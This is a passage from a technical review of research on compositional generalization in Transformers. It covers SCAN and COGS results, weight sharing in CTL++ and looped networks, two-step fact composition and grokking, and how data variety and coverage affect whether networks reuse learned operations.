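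The evidence concerns COGS, a set of English sentences paired with logical forms. Networks do fairly well with a familiar word in a new role, for example when "hedgehog" has only ever been a subject and now appears as an object. They do badly with a familiar structure in a new role, for example when phrases such as "on the plate" have only ever described objects and now describe a subject. Many researchers concluded that Transformers are poor at handling structure. Moisio and colleagues noticed that the training data contain a wide variety of words but very few ways to build each type of phrase, a number they call its type diversity. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way, since both join a determiner to a noun, while "a cat on a mat" counts as another.

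They made versions of COGS and over a hundred versions of SCAN with different amounts of this diversity. Generalization improved with diversity about equally for words and structures. Kumon and Yanaka found a similar effect on a smaller scale. When they added training sentences in which a relative clause described an indirect object, accuracy on the held-out phrases rose by about 40%.

These results weaken any claim that failure follows from the architecture, but they don't refute the argument from missing reuse, because varied data may improve generalization by encouraging reuse. A network can learn a separate pattern for each pair of verb and modifier when there are three verbs, but with hundreds of verbs, one shared operation would take much less capacity. One could test this by training the same network on more and less varied versions of SCAN and measuring how much the masks for different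 verbs overlap. Current evidence shows that the diversity of the data predicts generalization, but no one has established whether reuse explains the connection.

### SCAN and its successors in 2025 and 2026

The earlier SCAN results came from small networks trained from scratch, and such networks have improved less since then than one might expect. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) trained two-layer Transformers on the add-jump split with several schedules of weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. None of the networks got a complete answer right at any point in training. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that Transformers trained directly on SCAN still solve the random split but fail on longer commands and new templates.

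But the same paper describes a system, MIRAGE, that scores 99.59% on the full task and almost perfectly on every split. It was trained on randomly generated grammars, never on SCAN examples themselves. The choice of training data seems to matter at least as much as the benchmark's difficulty. An ordinary Transformer given the same library of rule schemas as extra input did worse on some splits and improved only slightly on length, so access to the rules was not enough without training to use them.

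*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning on the length split with a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Reinforcement learning did better throughout, particularly on answers of 24 to 26 actions, but accuracy still declined under both methods as answers got longer.

Other tests keep individual words equally common in the training and test sets but make their combinations as different as possible. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) finds these splits harder than add-jump. A method that reached 82% on the jump and "around right" splits stayed below 52% on these harder splits. On COGS, the original Transformers scored 96 to 99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16 to 35% on new ones, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization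 In Transformer Language Model* (2026).

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that success on SCAN doesn't necessarily demonstrate strong generalization. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) objects that SCAN and COGS put the whole composition in the input. A command such as "jump twice and walk" lists the steps, so a network only has to carry them out, not work out which steps would reach a goal.

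The original question is hard even to set up for large pretrained models. Moisio and colleagues report that pretrained language models have no trouble with the COGS sentences that small networks get wrong. But those models were trained on a great deal of English, which already includes phrases attached to subjects. Kumon and Yanaka trained their network from scratch for this reason.

Pruthi and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking whether the function, rather than the wording, is new to the model. They fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same thing as the test programs. Otherwise it barely improved, even though the model would have met the individual operations, which were ordinary, many times.

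## Whether enforcing reuse restores generalization

If networks fail on new combinations because they learn an operation separately in each place they need it, then a network that has to use the same weights at every step should succeed where ordinary networks fail. A simple example is a Transformer with shared layers, which applies one block of weights repeatedly, so anything the block learns is available at every step.

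### Is sharing weights enough?

*CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) tested shared layers on chains of functions. Each function is a random table that maps each of eight symbols to its own output symbol. The network receives the names of the functions and a starting symbol, such as "d a b 3". It has to apply b to 3, then a to the result, then d, and output only the final result.

The functions fall into two groups. In variant A ("alternating"), neighbouring functions in a training chain always come from different groups, while each test chain stays within one group. Variant R ("repeating") swaps these rules for training and test chains. In both variants the network also trains on every function by itself, so only a function's neighbours are new at test time.

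The researchers compared three networks. One was a Transformer with shared layers, and another was the neural data router, a modified version of it that they had designed to be more compositional. The third was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the chain from both ends. All three were essentially perfect on new chains of the kind they had trained on. These are the average accuracies on the new patterns over 25 runs:

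| Network | Variant A | Variant R |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with shared layers | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Neural data router | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Guessing among eight symbols gives an accuracy of 0.125, so the Transformer learned very little that helped it on variant A. Accuracy on variant R averaged 0.75 but varied widely between runs. Only 20% of the Transformers and 32% of the neural data routers got more than 95% of the variant R chains right, and none did so on variant A.

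Csordás and colleagues expected the shared input and output layers to push all the functions towards a shared representation of each symbol. To check, they picked an output symbol, say 6, and gave the network each function with the one input that the function maps to 6. They recorded the vector just before the output layer and measured how similar it was across functions.

In a neural data router that had failed on variant R, the vectors for the symbol 6 formed two clusters that exactly matched the two groups of functions, so the network had two codes for the same symbol. This did no harm during training, because functions from one group only processed results from their own group and the output layer could decode both codes. In a test chain, when a function from the second group passes a 6 to one from the first, the 6 is in a code that functions in the first group have never received, and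 the chain fails there. The vectors for 3 split only partially, and successful runs had no such clusters for any symbol.

The training error doesn't penalize a second code, just as nothing in the double-addition task pushed the network to send both pairs to one adder in the same form. But the evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The clusters come from a neural data router, not from the plain Transformer, which scored much lower on variant A. The researchers also recorded the vectors after a single function instead of in the middle of a chain, and they didn't try to repair a failed network by making its codes match.

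A third variant, S, tests how much contact between the groups a network needs to find a common code. During training, first-stage functions in each path feed only that path's second-stage functions or a set of functions that both paths share. The test sends results from the first stage of one path to the second stage of the other. Without the shared set, nothing in training would require the two paths to be compatible. With 32 functions in total, the neural data router reached 100% only when 16 of them were in the shared set and each of those received at least six of the eight symbols from both paths. The results for the other two networks were similar. So although the LSTM succeeded on A and R, it isn't generally good at finding a common code, and the researchers don't explain that success.

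### Does sharing layers help?

CTL++ had no Transformer without shared layers for comparison, so it left open whether sharing layers helps. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) made that comparison on a different task in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained small Transformers to combine two facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing down the intermediate step. The person who links the two facts, here Michelle, is called the bridge entity.

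The experiment uses an invented world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts about its relations to others, for 40,000 facts in total. The network trained on all of these facts and on two-step questions built from 95% of them. The other 2,000 facts never appeared in a training question. The out-of-distribution test uses questions built from two of these isolated facts, and the IID test uses new questions built from the 95%.

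The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when it still answered fewer than 10% of the IID questions correctly. Accuracy on these questions kept rising and was almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call such late generalization grokking. On questions built from isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero for 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues changed the network's internal activity at one position and layer at a time to trace how it answered. The first five of its eight layers look up the first fact and place the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. The upper layers then use the bridge entity and the second relation to look up the second fact, but they can retrieve only what their own weights store. The network therefore needs two copies of a fact, one in the lower layers for questions where it comes first and another in the upper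 layers for questions where it comes second.

The number of stored facts explains both why the network arrives at this arrangement and why it fails. Memorizing all the training questions in one of these experiments would require storing about 273,600 answers in addition to the 40,000 single facts, while two copies of each fact come to at most 80,000 items. Weight decay therefore gradually favours the two copies over memorization. But it doesn't favour storing an isolated fact in the upper layers, since no training question requires it there. When a test question needs that fact for its second step, the lower layers still produce the right bridge entity, but the upper layers don't contain the fact.

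This network duplicates a function, as the double-addition network does, but here the duplication has a consequence. Both copies look up facts, and one of them has trained on only 95% of the facts. Wang and colleagues inferred the second copy from the flow of activity and did not locate it in the weights, so a mask study of this network would be useful.

Giving the last four layers the same weights as the first four was meant to make the network use the same store of facts at both steps. With shared weights, accuracy on questions built from isolated facts rose, though much more slowly than accuracy on the IID questions.

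In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) examined this more systematically on the same kind of data by applying a block of four layers one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, the network is an ordinary four-layer Transformer, and it failed completely on the isolated facts. With two passes, it made real progress. The four-pass network converged after about 2,000 epochs (full runs through the training data), compared with about 7,000 for the two-pass network, and also took fewer hours of computing.

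The best control was an ordinary Transformer with eight separate layers, which does as much computation as two passes through the four-layer block and has more weights. It never scored above zero on isolated facts. Its internal activity showed the same pattern Wang and colleagues had found, with the correct bridge entity present but the second lookup failing. The two networks differ only in whether the second half reuses the first half's weights, so this is very direct evidence that sharing weights helps.

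Kohli and colleagues also trained networks on longer chains, adding one step at a time. Reaching questions with four steps took over 1.3 million updates, but each further step, up to more than 20, took fewer than about 8,000. This is consistent with the network having learned one lookup that it could repeat, since an extra step would then require another pass but hardly any new learning. Networks trained with enough passes could also answer questions longer than any in training if they ran more passes at test time. One trained with eight passes on questions of up to 16 steps could answer questions with 24. Too many passes made the answers worse again, and even at their best the networks were less confident on longer questions.

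Whether enforced reuse restores generalization depends on the test. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder version of the task, with two separate worlds of 500 entities and the same 50 relations in both. A network that applied the same weights in two passes learned every individual fact about both worlds but saw two-step questions only about the first. It correctly answered 71.1% of new two-step questions about the first world and 8.3% of those about the second. A network with twice as many weights and no sharing between passes scored less than 20% on the first world and about zero on the second.

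The network still failed, even though sharing had solved the storage problem by letting one set of weights hold the facts for both steps. Fu and colleagues found that the network had identified the bridge entity almost perfectly after the first pass. When they decoded the vector at the bridge position through the output layer, the correct entity had a probability of 1.000 in both worlds. But the vector was not much like the one that normally represents that entity as an input. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.33 in the first world and 0.27 in the second.

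These two results are compatible because the output layer only has to find the entity with the closest vector, and a similarity of 0.3 is well above the near-zero similarity of the others. The second pass is harder because its weights learned to look up facts from clean entity vectors, and now they receive a vector that is mostly something else.

Fu and colleagues tested this by editing the vector between the two passes. They replaced the vector h at the bridge position with

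(1 − α)h + αe

where e is the normal input vector of whichever entity the network considered most likely, and left all the weights alone. With α at 0.1, accuracy on the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, accuracy on both worlds was close to 100%. So the trained network already had the facts and could look them up twice, but the intermediate result reached the second lookup in the wrong form. This is the repair that the CTL++ experiments lacked. It also resembles the copied weights in the double-addition study.

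DiscoLoop builds the edit into the architecture. After each pass except the last, the network decodes every vector into probabilities over the vocabulary, averages all the words' input vectors, weighted by those probabilities, and adds the result to what it passes on. This made the network nearly perfect on both worlds. When the facts and questions were English sentences, it reached about 95% on the second world, where the plain looped network did poorly. Writing the intermediate result out as text has a similar effect, because the network then reads it back as an ordinary word. This may partly explain why, in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues, networks handled sequences whose overall effect was new to them only when they wrote out each intermediate string.

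Kohli and colleagues found strong generalization with plain sharing, while Fu and colleagues found very little. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in the tests. Kohli and colleagues held 5% of the facts out of the questions within a single world, so most entities in those facts still appeared as bridges in other training questions. In the second world of Fu and colleagues, no entity had ever been a bridge. But Fu and colleagues also trained their network for only 3,000 epochs, with two training questions for each fact in the first world, compared with 7.2 in Kohli and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues had found that this ratio largely determines how soon generalization appears. Longer training might have closed some of the gap without any change to the architecture.

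He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested whether a network that has learned to combine facts can also combine facts it learns afterwards. Their Transformers shared weights across layers and had grokked the task of Wang and colleagues, so they correctly answered questions built from isolated facts. He and colleagues then taught them 2,000 new facts while retraining them on some of the old facts and questions. The networks could answer questions that needed a new fact followed by an old one almost at once, but they failed when the new fact came second, even though they had found the right bridge entity.

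This is a problem for the view that shared layers amount to reuse, because a network that performs both lookups with one mechanism should be able to use a new fact in either. The failure could have the same cause as the one in *DiscoLoop*, which is that the network learns the new fact from a clean entity vector and then has to find it again from a noisier one. Realigning the vectors would be a simple test of this, but He and colleagues didn't try it. They report that the networks needed another long period of training, or much more data about the new facts, before they could use those facts in the second lookup.

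The same study gives a reason not to infer a mechanism from accuracy. He and colleagues trained one network on additional questions in which isolated facts came second. Late in training, it became accurate on the out-of-distribution questions, like a network that had grokked. But its intermediate layers did not contain the bridge entity when it answered, so it must have reached the answers some other way. When they taught this network new facts, it memorized them but could not combine them with old ones at all.

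### Is built-in reuse necessary?

For some tasks, a standard Transformer's reuse of weights across positions is enough for it to generalize. Wang and colleagues also trained their unshared network to compare two entities, such as deciding which of two people is younger. They again held some of the facts, here 10%, out of all the training comparisons. This time the network did generalize to comparisons that involved only these facts, although again only after long training.

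Unlike the two-step task, comparing two ages doesn't require the network to find the first fact before looking up the second, so it can look up both in the same layers, at different positions. Its activity suggested that it stored each fact only once, in the lower layers, and compared the values higher up. A fact it had learned only in isolation would then have been in the same place as all the others. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits the explanation of the two-step failure well.

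*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) went further and removed the two-step failure from an unshared Transformer by changing only the training data. The tokens of a two-step question are the starting entity, the first relation and the second relation, in that order. The bridge entity appears inside the network at the second position, but a single fact has its entity in the first position and its relation in the second. Venuto and Venuto therefore presented every fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved the entity to the second position and the relation to the third. This put the isolated facts in the positions that a second lookup uses, although the training data still contained no two-step questions about them.

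The experiment used a small, dense world of 200 entities, each with all 20 relations, and an eight-layer network of the same kind that Wang and colleagues used. With the extra format, accuracy on questions built from isolated facts rose late in training and reached 100%, but without it accuracy stayed near zero.

They then removed parts of the recipe, one at a time:

- When only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, and the other facts did not, the network failed on questions about isolated facts.
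- When all the other facts but only some of the isolated ones appeared in it, accuracy improved only partly.
- When the training data contained no two-step questions, the network failed on every kind of two-step question, including those about ordinary facts.

The first ablation rules out the simplest explanation, that a fact only has to appear in the right position. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the ordinary facts link the training questions to the new format. The network looks these facts up in the second step of training questions and also sees them in the new format, so it learns to process both in the same way, and the isolated facts benefit because they share the format. This is a reasonable guess, but the lower layers already store all the facts and could look them up one position later without storing anything new. The experiments don't settle why training tends to involve the upper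 layers.

Venuto and Venuto did not examine the weights either, so we can only infer whether the network reuses one store of facts or builds a second copy. A second copy is much more likely, because the layers have separate weights and the second lookup has to come after the first. A single copy could serve every question only if the network stored each fact in a higher layer than any fact that precedes it in a question. That is impossible in a world this dense, where the same fact comes first in one question and second in another.

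The second ablation also suggests that the network learned a second copy of the facts. Every isolated fact was also in the training data in its ordinary format. If the new format had taught the network to consult one common store, the isolated facts that never appeared in that format should have become available too. Instead, the benefit was limited, as one would expect if the network has to learn the second copy fact by fact. A sharper test would compare accuracy on questions whose second fact had appeared in the new format with accuracy on questions whose second fact had not. Weight masks could also settle the question if one trained a mask on the facts in their ordinary format, deleted the weights it keeps in the hidden layers, and tested whether the network could still complete facts in the new format.

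Two further results limit the finding. In the larger world that Wang and colleagues had used, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy began to rise much later and did not reach 100% within the same number of steps. Venuto and Venuto expect that longer training would get there, but they didn't have the resources to check. Partial exposure, which had helped somewhat in the small world, had no effect in the large one. They also judged success by accuracy alone, which can be misleading, since the network of He and colleagues answered without finding the bridge entity.

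Still, the result counts against the claim that systematic generalization requires reuse. A Transformer without shared layers answered every kind of test question, very probably with two copies of its facts, because the training data gave both copies everything they needed. This approach requires each fact to appear in both roles during training. For 4,000 facts in an artificial world, that takes a few thousand extra examples, but nobody can rewrite all of a language model's training text this way. Sharing layers makes the extra examples unnecessary, at least on the test of Kohli and colleagues.

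### Variety and scale

If a second copy works as long as it has trained on the right cases, then accuracy should depend on how well the training data covers the places where each operation can occur. Pruthi and colleagues measured this coverage for sequences of functions. For each position in the sequence, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare how often each function occurred there in the training data and in the test data. Identical frequencies give a divergence of 0. If one of six functions comes first in 1% of the training sequences but in half of the test sequences, and the other five share the rest equally, the divergence for the first position is about 1.6.

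As this number grew, accuracy fell steadily, both for networks that learned only from final results and for those that also wrote out each intermediate string. Writing out the steps puts every result into a common code, but evidently it doesn't make a network treat a function the same way at every position in the sequence. Accuracy also fell as the pairs of neighbouring functions in the test data became less like those in training, especially with functions such as sorting a string. When the functions were random tables, however, networks that had rarely met a pair were hardly affected, and performance dropped only when pairs were missing from training. The networks may have learned each function partly as specific to a position. An absolute position encoding, which gives each position a fixed code, should encourage that. On the random tables, the networks that had one and wrote out their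 steps were more sensitive to shifts in position than those with relative encodings. But nobody has looked for separate copies of a function in the weights of these networks.

The study by He and colleagues contains a similar result for shared layers. When they added training questions that used each isolated fact as the first fact in some questions and the second in others, the network learned to answer the test questions correctly within about 300,000 steps instead of about a million. It found the bridge entity in the same way as the network that had grokked without the added questions, and it had the same strengths and weaknesses with new facts. In this setting, broader coverage and longer training led to the same solution.

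Coverage of single operations doesn't seem to be enough, however. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, trained language models to transform strings by applying functions in sequence, with every step written out. After learning from correct solutions that combined three functions, the models got 4.8% right on unseen combinations of four. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final string. Practice on single functions raised the score to 14.8%, and the same amount of practice on combinations of three raised it to 42.6%.

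In another experiment, they left eight of the 24 functions out of the reinforcement learning. Adding these functions back in isolation helped little on longer sequences, whereas adding them back within combinations restored much of the lost accuracy. The same was true when they left out one way of passing results between steps, which they treat as a separate skill. This agrees with the third ablation of Venuto and Venuto, whose network learned nothing about two-step questions from single facts, whatever their format.

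Kong and colleagues describe their results as reinforcement learning breaking solutions down into reusable modules. But their modules are steps in a written solution, not sets of weights, and a model can write the same kind of step in two places using different weights each time. Their experiments are therefore good evidence about what training data should contain, but no evidence about the reuse of weights, which is what the mask studies measure.

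More data usually also means more varied data, which makes it hard to tell whether scale alone would be enough for generalization. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount and the variety of data separately for image models. They found that generalization depended on the variety of concepts and combinations, not on the amount of data by itself. Models trained on enough combinations represented an image as a sum of parts, as if the vector for a red square were a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". Uselis and colleagues prove that a model with this structure can generalize perfectly from a few combinations. Such a model has the same code for "red" whatever the shape, and the failed networks in CTL++ lacked this kind of shared code. DINO and CLIP, two widely used pretrained image models, did better than chance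 on the paper's tests but far from perfectly, which suggests that they have only part of this structure.

The same holds for the two-step task, which uses language-like data. When Wang and colleagues enlarged their world but kept the number of training questions per fact constant, the network generalized just as late and still failed on isolated facts. Larger networks learned in fewer steps but failed in the same way. Pruthi and colleagues cite *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) among the studies in which success depends on training data that contain every operation, or combination of operations, in the relevant places. If so, scaling helps when it adds that coverage, which would be consistent with Wang and colleagues' results.

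Pretrained language models have had both scale and variety, but they still have trouble with the second lookup. According to Venuto and Venuto, Yang and colleagues found that signs of the first lookup became clearer as models grew, while performance on the second hardly changed. Venuto and Venuto also describe an experiment in which Biran and colleagues (2024) took the activity of a later layer, where the model had already found the bridge entity, and inserted it into an earlier layer. This corrected up to 66% of the questions the model had answered wrongly. The insertion lets the earlier layers run again with the bridge entity available, much as sharing layers does. For the corrected questions, the second fact must already have been stored in the model, but in layers before the one where it found the bridge entity.
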